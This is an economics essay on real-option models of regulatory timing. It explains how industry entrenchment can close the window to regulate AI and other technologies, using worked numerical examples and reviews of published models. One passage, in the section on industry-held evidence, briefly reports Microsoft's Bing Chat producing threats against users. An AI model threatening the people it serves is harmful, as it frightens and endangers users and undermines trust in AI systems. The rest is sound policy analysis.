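# Industry entrenchment and the expiring option to regulate

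## Option models of when to regulate

Governments often have to decide whether to regulate a technology before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Regulating early may cost a great deal and prevent nothing, but waiting may allow damage that a later rule won't undo. Economists model this as a timing problem in which the government holds an *option to regulate*, meaning it can adopt a rule now or later but doesn't have to. The idea comes from finance, where an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A *real option* is the same kind of choice about a real action, such as building a factory or passing a law. The economic case for waiting to regulate rests on the fact that an option can be worth more kept than used.

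The case for waiting also assumes that the government will still be able to regulate later. While a government gathers evidence, the industry may gain money, users, legal protection and economic weight, which make rules on it harder to adopt. This process is called *entrenchment*. If entrenchment goes far enough, the government can no longer act on what it has learned.

### Why waiting can be worth something

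Waiting has option value only if the step is hard to undo and useful information is still to come. A government that could repeal a rule and recover all the costs would lose nothing by trying the rule at once. If there is nothing left to learn, delay just postpones the same decision.

The argument goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In the paper, a planner must decide whether to develop a valley now or leave it wild, without knowing how much people will later value it in its natural state. Development is irreversible, but the planner can still develop a wild valley later. A planner who compares average benefits and ignores the chance to learn will therefore develop too readily. The planner should count the value of keeping the choice open, called the *quasi-option value*, as an added benefit of preservation. This value exists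 even though the planner in the model is indifferent to risk. The economist Claude Henry published much the same result in the same year.

Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy in such cases will "generally involve some restriction of the activity". But many later writers have used the same reasoning to argue that regulators should hold back.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck considered a firm deciding whether to build a plant. The firm cannot recover the whole cost if things go badly, does not know its future profits, and has some freedom over when to build. Building uses up the option to wait, so the firm should count the value of that option as part of the plant's cost and build only if it expects to do better than break even on average.

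*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this option value relates to the older quasi-option value. The two are closely related but can give different numbers. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Dixit and Pindyck's measure also accounts for the cost of the delay.

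### A worked example

Suppose a rule has a one-time, unrecoverable cost of 40. The technology has a 0.4 probability of being harmful. If it is harmful, it does damage of 20 in the first period and 100 in the second; otherwise it does none. The rule stops all damage from the moment of adoption, and by the start of the second period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful. For simplicity, costs and benefits count the same in either period. The table gives the value of each course of action compared with never regulating.

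| | Harmful (probability 0.4) | Harmless (probability 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 120 − 40 = 80 | −40 | 8 |
| Wait, then act only if harmful | 100 − 40 = 60 | 0 | 24 |

Acting now is worth 0.4 × 120 − 40 = 8, and waiting is worth 0.4 × (100 − 40) = 24. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the rule today because its value is positive, even though waiting is worth 16 more.

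The 16 is an average saving minus an average loss. If the technology is harmless, a government that waited has saved 40, or 0.6 × 40 = 24 on average. If it is harmful, the government has let through damage of 20, or 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average. (These figures match the ones in the table only because of the inputs chosen.) The 24 saved through better information is the quasi-option value, and the 16 left after subtracting the loss from delay is the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense.

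If first-period damage were above 60 instead of 20, acting now would be better than waiting. Acting now is also worth more if the rule is easier to undo. If the government could recover two-thirds of the 40 after finding the technology harmless, acting now and waiting would be worth the same.

The value of 24 depends on the assumption that if the government finds in the second period that the technology is harmful, it will certainly succeed in adopting the rule. The rule must also still cost 40 and be as strong as it could have been at the start. This means that nothing that happened in the first period, while the product was on sale and its makers were earning money, has made the rule harder to adopt, more costly or weaker. Any doubt about this lowers the 24 but does not change the 8.

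### Sunk costs against lasting damage

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) applied the method to pollution and found two kinds of irreversibility with opposite effects on when to regulate. A power company can't recover the money it spends on scrubbers, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and a ruined ecosystem may never recover, which is a reason to act early. Standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so it can lead to regulation that is too early or too late.

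Which effect is larger depends on factors such as how long the pollutant lasts and how much of the policy's cost can be recovered. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) worked through a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of accumulated pollutant now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. With a discount rate of 4 percent and 2 percent of the pollutant decaying each year, adopting the policy now has a net present value of $500 million, but waiting ten years is worth $87 million more. If only 1 percent decays each year, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the decay rate stays at 2 percent but the government can recover 90 percent of the cost when the damage turns out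 to be low.

More uncertainty strengthens the case for delay. When Pindyck widened the two possible damage figures to zero and $40, keeping the same average, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting is valuable because it spares society an expensive policy that it would regret if damage turned out to be low. The high figure doesn't affect the result, because in that case the government in the model has the policy in place after year ten whether or not it waited. If there were a real chance that the government could not act in year ten, the high figure would matter too.

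The effect can be large. In the 1998 version, the government can act at any moment and the damage per ton drifts at random. Adopting a policy then makes sense only if its benefits are at least γ/(γ − 1) times its costs, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. At a discount rate of 4 percent, with no trend in damage and a volatility of 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so benefits must be at least twice the costs. Pindyck derived this threshold on the premise that adopting a policy is "rarely a now or never proposition".

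### The argument in policy debates

US federal agencies analyse their major rules under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The September 2003 version applies. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but in early 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the replacement and reinstate the older text. Under the 2003 text, an agency can count the option to delay as a benefit when time will reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, but it also has to weigh the harm that occurs in the meantime.

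A draft of the 2023 revision suggested options analysis for cases such as exhaustible resources and endangered species. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's comment on that draft, urged using it for regulation generally, arguing that rules themselves are hard to undo. Its main evidence is a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. This is weak support, since a rule may stay unchanged because it works.

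Option reasoning does not always favour delay, because a government can adopt a rule provisionally, watch what happens and drop it if the results are poor. In *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, Spitzer and Talley (2014) argued that agencies should be free to count what they learn this way as a benefit of acting, but thought that regulators were probably too keen on such experiments and judges too resistant to them. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. They still advise policymakers to err on the side of caution, given the possible scale of the harm.

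Rinehart (2025) drew the opposite lesson in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued against rushing to pass AI bills, especially in the states. Regulators can act now or "hold their authority in reserve", so he thinks a new rule should have to justify the flexibility it uses up. He adds that the US government already has powers it can use in the meantime, counting more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and powers to recall products. These make waiting less risky than it sounds for familiar harms such as fraud, but they help less with harms that existing powers do not cover. Rinehart also says little about irreversible damage, the other half of Pindyck's problem, and he assumes that regulators will still be able to use their authority later.

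Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) examine more closely how the option might be lost. In *Radical Optionality*, they propose that governments avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Their proposals include reporting and transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and hiring technical experts. These measures take years to put in place. They warn that if a government starts only once the dangers are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

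They see a second threat in *preemption*, where a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a matter. Congress passes few laws, so a broad ban on state AI rules would probably stay in place with no federal rules to replace them.

Winter and Bullock accept that a government can lose its options by being unprepared or by tying its own hands. They do not discuss an industry growing strong enough to stop a prepared government. If dire risks appear, they write, a substantive response "could be both necessary and politically inevitable". Government capacity would make such a response better, but not necessarily more likely, since even a well-staffed agency needs a legislature willing to give it powers.

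### Three economic models of AI regulation

Economists have also built formal models of regulating AI while learning about its dangers. They disagree about how fast to go, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how a society learns.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the new technology's power, and each might be unable to switch back. People learn about the risk as time passes, because every year without a disaster makes them more confident that there will be none. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology slowly, starting in the sectors where the damage would be smallest.

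In their numerical example, the disaster has a 20 percent chance of being real, and if real, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent, because a more powerful technology does more damage. Private firms would adopt it faster, since they bear only part of the damage. The remedies are taxes on use or a ban on the new technology in the riskiest sectors until a set date.

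The chance of getting stuck resembles one part of entrenchment, a society's dependence on a product. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that cannot give up language models even after finding that the models harm learning. But the chance is fixed for each sector and does not depend on the industry's size. It also concerns the technology, not the government, so the regulator can impose taxes and bans at any date and keep them in force for decades.

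Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms come to light only when people use a technology, so slow adoption delays learning about them. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, does damage of 2 if it is harmful, and is harmful with probability 0.6. Releasing it to everyone causes an average loss of 0.2 in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. With probability 0.4, it proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. This average gain of 0.4, slightly discounted for the delay, outweighs the first-period loss, so even a pessimistic planner should release AI at once.

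If the news is bad, Gans's planner goes from universal adoption to none in a single step. Gans also solves a case in which adoption is irreversible and an optimistic planner moves more slowly, but the reason for the irreversibility is "left unmodelled". He puts the concentration of political power outside the paper's scope, while granting that it may affect how well learning works. These omissions matter more for his result than for the other two, because the wide release that produces the evidence also produces the customers and revenue that an industry could use to resist a withdrawal.

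Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy between waiting and full release. In their model, the developer is more optimistic about risks than the rest of society, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. Ordinary taxes on harm then fail, because a developer who expects little damage also expects to pay little tax. The best policy is for the regulator to control release directly. Where uncertainty is high, the regulator orders a trial on a limited number of users, then either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. A small trial would leave the regulator with a smaller industry to confront if the results are bad, so this scheme is less exposed to entrenchment than Gans's. Where uncertainty is low, however, the product goes to the whole population at once. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that release is reversible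 and that the regulator can still set the number of permitted users to zero in the second period.

So in all three papers, the regulator is certain to keep its power to make the rule. The worry about losing control is much older than these models. David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology early on but does not yet know what needs changing, and that by the time it knows, the technology is so well established that change is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. The three models treat the early ignorance in careful detail, but they represent the later loss of control, at most, as a technology that is hard to abandon.

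## What changes when the option can expire

In the worked example, acting now is worth 8, and waiting is worth 24 only if the option to regulate survives intact. A *regulatory window* is a period in which a substantive rule could realistically pass, and *closure* is the loss of that window. Closure takes four forms: a law bars the rule, political opposition blocks it, the rule passes only in a weaker version, or people depend on the product so much that the rule becomes far more expensive. All four make waiting less valuable. The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates of the risk for any real industry.

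### A lost, weaker or costlier rule

Suppose a legal bar or political opposition may stop the rule altogether, and let s be the probability that the option to regulate survives into the second period. The technology is harmful with probability 0.4, and in that case a late rule gains 60, so waiting is worth 0.4 × s × 60 = 24s. Acting now is still worth 8, so the two choices are equal when s is one third. A government can therefore tolerate a large risk of losing the option. Even when that risk is 60 percent, waiting is worth 9.6, which is more than acting now.

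Weakening the later rule reduces the value of waiting more than proportionally if the rule's benefits shrink but its cost does not. If the rule prevents only a fraction d of the second-period damage and still costs 40, waiting is worth 0.4 × (100d − 40). At d = 0.6 this equals 8, so losing 40 percent of the rule's strength removes two-thirds of the value of waiting. If the cost fell in proportion, waiting would be worth 24d, and acting now would become better only if d fell below one third.

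Political compromise can lower d, and so can the spread of the harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that an early intervention, made with little information, may prevent a harm that a later, better-informed one cannot. It compares this to lockdowns and border closures, which work far better before a pandemic has spread. If half the users could not give up a dangerous technology, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a late rule might stop only half the damage. Then d would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth 4.

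The rule can also cost more once users depend on the product, since they have to replace equipment, retrain staff or do without something their work relies on. If the later cost is 80 instead of 40, waiting is worth 0.4 × (100 − 80) = 8.

These losses can occur together. If the rule would cost c later, the value of waiting is 0.4 × s × (100d − c), or zero if the rule would cost more than the harm it prevents.

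| Chance the option survives (s) | Share of later damage prevented (d) | Later cost (c) | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 24 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 |
| 2/3 | 0.9 | 60 | 8 |

A survival chance of 0.5 alone would reduce the value of waiting to 12, and a rule at 80 percent strength alone would reduce it to 16. In either case, the government should still wait. Together they reduce the value of waiting to 8, the same as the value of acting now.

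The more a government gains by waiting, the more risk it can accept of losing the option to regulate. In Pindyck's $2 billion pollution policy, a 15 percent chance of losing the option during the ten-year wait would cancel the $87 million advantage of waiting. With his wider range of possible damage, the chance would have to be about 50 percent to cancel the advantage. Greater uncertainty about harm therefore increases both the gain from waiting and the risk a government can accept.

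### Survival when the product is harmful

In these formulas, s is the chance that the option survives if the product turns out to be harmful. If the product is harmless, the government has no use for the rule and loses nothing when the option expires. Averaging the chance of survival over both cases can therefore be misleading.

Suppose the average chance of survival is 0.6. Putting that into the formula makes waiting worth 14.4, well above 8. But the average might combine a survival chance of about 0.87 for a harmless product with only 0.2 for a harmful one. Using the chance for a harmful product, waiting is worth 24 × 0.2 = 4.8, which is less than 8, so the government should act now. This pattern is plausible where heavy use causes the damage, because heavy use also earns the industry money it can spend on resisting rules.

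Banks face a similar problem when the party that owes them money under a contract is most likely to default just when it owes the most. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international standards for banks, calls this *specific wrong-way risk* when it comes from the nature of the deal. A bank that looked only at the average chance of default would overestimate its protection, just as a government does when it relies on the average chance of passing a rule.

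The formal models of AI regulation can accommodate this correction. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. They multiply that loss by the chance that the sector cannot switch back, so being stuck matters only if the disaster happens.

Gans's argument for releasing AI to everyone at once depends heavily on the planner being able to withdraw a harmful product. In his example, the product is harmful with probability 0.6. If the planner can always withdraw a harmful product, release gains 0.2 on average over the two periods, ignoring discounting. If withdrawal fails, the product causes a net loss of 1 in the second period. The average gain is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 × (1 − s), where s is the probability that withdrawal succeeds. When s is below two thirds, the average gain is negative and the planner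 should keep the product off the market, even though release would reveal whether it is safe.

Real harm can also make a rule easier to pass. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, drawing on work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains that growing attention to an issue is often negative, which can break the hold of the groups that dominated policy and protected the status quo. Suppose a scandal gives the option a survival chance of 0.6 if the product is harmful, against 0.1 if it is harmless. Using the average chance of 0.3 would make waiting worth 7.2 and favour acting now. The correct calculation uses 0.6, which makes waiting worth 14.4, so the government should wait. Whether entrenchment defeats the case for waiting therefore depends on whether visible harm strengthens a government more than the harmful product has strengthened its makers.

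### A constant risk of closure

The two-period example gives the government one later chance to act, but real governments can act in any year, and the window can close in any year. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel solved the equivalent problem for private firms in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). They considered a firm holding back a new product that would become worthless if a rival brought out a better or cheaper version, and treated the chance to launch it as an option with an unknown expiry date. If expiry is equally likely at every moment and unrelated to the project's value, it has the same effect as a higher discount rate. They noted that the analysis also applies to public decisions, such as whether to build a canal through the Everglades.

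Let λ be the *closure rate*, the chance per year that the government permanently loses the option to regulate. Let r be the discount rate and B the present value of the rule's benefits if the government adopts it today. B has no trend but moves randomly with volatility σ. The rule costs C.

While the government waits, its option has a value F that depends on B. Random movements in B add to this value at the rate ½σ²B²F″, where F″ measures how sharply F curves, because the government can use the rule after a rise and leave it unused after a fall. Discounting and the risk of closure reduce the value at the rate (r + λ)F. The two must balance. This makes F proportional to B raised to the power β, where β is the solution above 1 of

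½σ²β(β − 1) = r + λ.

At the point where the government should act, the option is worth exactly B − C, the net gain from acting, and a small rise in B increases the option's value and the net gain by the same amount. These two conditions imply that the government should act when B reaches β/(β − 1) times C. When λ is zero, β is the same as γ in Pindyck's pollution formula.

The table uses a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent a year. The last column gives the value of keeping the option open when the rule would only break even today.

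| Closure rate (λ) | Chance the window is still open after 10 years | β | Act when benefits reach | Option value at break-even, per 100 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 × cost | 25 |
| 0.08 | 45% | 3 | 1.5 × cost | 15 |
| 0.20 | 14% | 4 | 1.33 × cost | 11 |

The top row gives the same multiple of 2 as Pindyck's formula. An 8 percent closure rate removes half of the margin above cost, but bringing the multiple down to 1.1 would require a closure rate λ of about 2.16, at which the window would stay open for less than six months on average. A moderate risk of closure therefore greatly affects the timing of a rule, but waiting still has value.

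This formula covers only complete loss of the option. A later rule that is weaker or more expensive needs the separate corrections for d and c. The formula also depends on McDonald and Siegel's condition that expiry is unrelated to the project's value. If windows tend to close when B is high, the government loses its most valuable chances and should act at a lower multiple than the table gives. It loses little if they tend to close when B is low.

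### What expiry cannot justify

The multiple never falls below 1, however high λ is. At the extreme, the government must adopt the rule now or never. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, Pindyck (2005) explains that the ordinary cost-benefit test is correct in that case, because there is no option to wait. Expiry can remove the premium on waiting, but it cannot justify a rule whose expected benefits are smaller than its costs.

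If the probability of harm in the two-period example is 0.3 instead of 0.4, acting now is worth 0.3 × 120 − 40 = −4. The government then does better not to act, even if it is certain to lose the option tomorrow. Someone who thinks it should still act has to argue that the harm is more likely or more serious than the example assumes, or that society should accept an expected loss to avoid the worst outcomes. Those may be good arguments, but the option's expiry doesn't strengthen them.

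The possibility of repeal weakens the case for acting now. The value of 8 holds only if an early rule stays in force through the second period, but an industry strong enough to block a later rule may also be strong enough to repeal an earlier one. If the rule stays in force with probability q when the technology is harmful, acting now is worth 0.4 × (20 + 100q) − 40. This falls to zero at q = 0.8, which is a 20 percent chance of repeal. By comparison, when repeal is impossible, the chance of closure has to reach 67 percent before acting now is worth as much as waiting. An early rule might reduce the risk of repeal by slowing the industry's growth, but supporters of early action have to show that it does.

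A cheap measure that helps preserve the option to regulate later can be worthwhile even when the full rule is not. Suppose the option has a 0.3 chance of surviving in the harmful case, and a measure costing 5 would raise that chance to 0.8. With the original 0.4 probability of harm, waiting alone is worth 7.2, acting now is worth 8, and waiting with the measure is worth 24 × 0.8 − 5 = 14.2. At a 0.3 probability of harm, the full rule fails the cost-benefit test, but the measure still raises the value of waiting from 5.4 to 9.4.

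A limit on growth is one candidate. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a firm that can expand a technology but cannot shrink it again. The firm and the regulator learn about the technology's dangers as it expands and as time passes. The firm may care too little about harm to others, and the regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns or what it wants. The regulator gets the best guarantee against a bad outcome by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as news arrives. The firm can still expand more slowly than the cap allows if it learns something worrying. Limiting expansion now keeps open the option of stopping later, but it delays the benefits if the technology is safe.

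In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is under certain conditions the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one later. The regulator would therefore be willing to keep the policy, but the model assumes that it would also have the power to do so. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion gives time to build institutions and find ways of reducing harm. Slower expansion could also lower λ by keeping the industry smaller while the evidence comes in. But a cap tight enough to do that is a serious restriction, and the industry has every reason to fight it as it would fight the full rule.

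### Estimating the closure rate

To estimate λ, researchers would need to record when each regulatory window opened, whether and when it closed, and what closed it. The simplest estimate is the number of closures divided by the total years the windows were open. Four closures in 50 years would give a rate of 0.08, but with so few events the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.20. At the discount rate and volatility in the table, that interval means the government should act at some multiple between 1.75 and 1.33, which is a wide range for a costly rule.

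The dates are hard to establish because a legislature that never votes on a rule leaves little evidence of whether it could have passed one, and because a defeat does not always close the option. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied local referendums on land preservation in the United States from 1988 to 2012. Municipalities that lost a vote tended to try again soon, and about half of the second attempts succeeded. Counting every first defeat as a permanent closure would have greatly overstated λ. But these votes did not generally pit a town against a national industry, so their success rate is a poor guide to the prospects of rules on a large technology company.

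The choice of cases can also distort the estimate. Long, bitter fights over regulation attract more study than rules that an industry quietly accepted, which would make closure look more common than it is. Researchers also need enough cases in which the product proved harmful, since those determine the value of waiting. To test whether entrenchment causes closure, they have to separate industry pressure from other obstacles. For example, a divided legislature can fail to pass a rule that no company opposes. Such failures still matter to a government deciding whether to wait, but they are not evidence of industry power.

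Even a good estimate of the past rate may not hold in future. λ may rise as an industry gains money and users, or fall as voters pay more attention or companies lose political allies. If the government expects λ to rise, it should act at a lower multiple than today's rate implies, because the option will lose its value faster. Learning can have the opposite effect. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that watches the costs of pollution to learn whether they are trending up or down, and can make one permanent cut in emissions at any time. The option never expires in this model, and as information accumulates, the government should demand more confidence that costs are rising before it acts. A rising closure rate would lower the required confidence.

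A closed window can also reopen. Suppose λ is 0.08 and a closed window reopens after ten years on average. Solving the equations for the open and closed periods together gives a multiple of about 1.85, compared with 1.5 if closure is permanent and 2 if it never happens. If reopening takes 50 years on average, the multiple is about 1.65. *Optimal Stopping with Randomly Arriving Stopping Opportunities* (2023) studies decisions that are possible only at random moments, including cases where the arrival of those moments depends on the size of the reward. If windows for regulation reopen mainly when the harm is large, a government loses less by waiting than it would if they reopened at the same average rate regardless of harm.

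## Why the chance to regulate may shrink, and how long a missed one lasts

The closure rate λ in these formulas is an assumption. An industry's growth could raise it in several ways, and a government would need a different response to each. A separate question is how long a lost chance stays lost. Economists have begun to answer it by following policies for decades after close votes.

### A few companies against many voters

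Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help win it. Suppose a rule would save 50 million consumers $4 a year each and cost five companies $20 million a year each. Consumers would gain $200 million in total, and the companies would lose only $100 million. But each consumer would gain only $4 a year, and one more campaigner would hardly change the outcome. Each company could spend millions to defeat the rule and still come out ahead. Small groups can also reward members who contribute, so they often beat much larger ones. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

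George Stigler built on this idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products or fixed prices. His theory therefore applies less to rules that an industry blocks than to closure by weakening, in which rules pass in a form the industry likes.

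In one test, Stigler compared the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were stricter where trucks competed most with railways, and looser where many farmers had trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Trucks carried only about 4 percent of intercity freight in 1930, so the railways were helping to restrict a rival while it was still small. An established industry can speed up the regulation of a new one that competes with it.

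Stigler's general claim goes well beyond this evidence. Another ProMarket essay, written 50 years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare.

### Investments that make a policy worth defending

Olson and Stigler explain why an industry may be powerful. That alone doesn't justify acting early, because the industry might have been able to block the rule just as easily at the start. Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, raised the same difficulty about subsidies that outlive their purpose. If farmers can organise to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised to get it in the first place. For the earlier decision to matter, having the subsidy must change the politics in some way.

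Coate and Morris argue that firms invest to benefit from a policy, and then have more to lose if it ends. In their model, a firm can work in either of two sectors over two periods, and a policy makes one sector more profitable. Suppose the firm earns 10 per period in its present sector. In the other it would earn 16 with the policy and 6 without it. Each move between sectors costs the firm 2, and the policy costs the public 12 per period. In the second period, the firm can offer a politician money to adopt the policy. The politician cares about both money and the public good, and will accept a loss of 0.8 to society for each 1 received.

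| Second period | Firm has not moved | Firm has already moved |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from the policy | (16 − 2) − 10 = 4 | 16 − (10 − 2) = 8 |
| Society's loss from the policy | 10 − (16 − 2 − 12) = 8 | (10 − 2) − (16 − 12) = 4 |
| Payment the politician needs | 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 | 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 |
| Does the firm pay? | No | Yes |

A firm that has already moved will pay 4 more for the policy than one that has not. The difference is twice the cost of moving, because the firm no longer has to pay to enter the new sector and would have to pay to leave it. The politician also asks for less, because ending the policy would now force the firm into a costly move. With these numbers, a firm starting in its present sector moves in the first period only if the policy is already in force. The policy therefore continues into the second period if it was in force in the first, and otherwise is never adopted.

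This argument applies to a new technology if the absence of a rule is treated as the favourable policy. Companies build products, data centres or sales networks that are profitable only while there is no rule, and will then spend more to prevent one. Firms can also help keep a rule in place, since those that have invested in complying with it may not want it repealed.

Coate and Morris draw two further results from the model. First, a temporary restriction can have a permanent effect. If a foreign lender pays a government to drop the policy for one period, the firm may move away and no longer find the policy worth paying to restore. A brief limit on an industry's growth might work in the same way. Second, a politician may refuse a policy that would benefit everyone for a single period if they expect it to persist. Similarly, a government might refuse a trial of a new technology if it doubted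 it could end the trial, and so lose what it would have learned.

The model assumes that only the firm lobbies and that voters cannot respond by electing a stricter politician. If citizens were as well organised as the firm, the policy would fail. When there are several firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and then the policy may not persist. Growth that brings in many small companies may therefore entrench an industry less than the same growth shared among five large ones. The effect disappears if moving costs nothing, so a testable prediction is that policies should last longer where firms have sunk more money into them.

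The political difficulty of reversing a decision also affects how far a regulator should go at each step. Zhao (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, models an agency that sets a pollution standard while unsure of the damage. If the agency can never reverse the direction of its policy, greater uncertainty should make it move less, whether it is tightening or loosening the standard. Allowing a new product onto the market resembles loosening a standard that cannot be tightened later, if the product's makers will be able to block later restrictions. However, Zhao takes the political difficulty of changing policy as given and does not link it to the industry's size.

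### Users and workers with something to lose

An industry's workers and customers can also help defend it politically. Coate and Morris describe a model by Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull in which current technology policy affects which skills workers learn. Those skills determine who would gain or lose from later technologies, and so how people vote on them. Entrenchment in this model works through majority voting and needs no political donations. Customers can become a constituency too, as Uber's riders did when the company called on them to oppose city rules.

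Political scientists call such effects *policy feedback*. In *Policy Feedback*, Béland and colleagues review three decades of work on how existing policies shape later politics. One possible reason for these effects is that people fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. Coate and Morris find this plausible in some cases, but object that it is hard to know in advance what people will see as already theirs.

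Voters can also block a rule without any help from an industry. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that a majority may reject a reform that a majority would support once it was in place. Suppose 40 voters out of 100 know they would each gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose 1/3, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have been better off and voted to keep it. A researcher who saw only the defeat might wrongly blame lobbying.

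### Evidence in the industry's hands

A government that waits for evidence before regulating depends partly on companies, which hold much of the evidence about their own products. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this gives companies influence over when regulators learn enough to act. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI browsing assistant that sometimes produced threats against users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Companies also do or fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company.

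Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science and then argued that the evidence was too weak to justify action. The dangers in all four cases turned out to be real. These cases are good evidence that the tactic exists, but they don't show how often a call for more research is sensible. They also criticise a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should have known about those interests, though the article's argument could still be right.

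In the worked example, everyone knows by the second period whether the technology is harmful. Suppose instead that, if the technology is harmful, the evidence stays hidden with probability h. A government that sees no evidence of harm will think harm less likely than before and, given what it knows, will be right not to adopt the rule. Waiting is then worth 24 × (1 − h), so hidden evidence reduces that value in the same way a blocked rule does, even if the industry has no political power.

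The remedy may be less burdensome, however. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules that produce more evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one. In the worked example, each ten-point cut in h is worth 2.4, so even a measure with a modest effect could justify some paperwork.

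Companies may fight these measures too, because the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, the evidence will have persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of collecting it. This answers the charge of overreach well, but it also explains why an industry with something to hide would not accept a reporting rule as a harmless compromise.

### What happens after a close vote

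Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, has produced the broadest evidence on how long a policy decision lasts. His paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), covers more than 800 US state policies that went to close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that passed with policies that failed, all by 2.5 percentage points or less. Luck plays a large part in such close results, so the two groups should be alike in most other ways, and later differences between them should come from the vote itself. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*.

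*How long do policy changes matter*, by zdgroff, reports that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of narrow losers. Many of the losers were adopted within the first few years or decades after the vote, and the gap barely narrowed after that.

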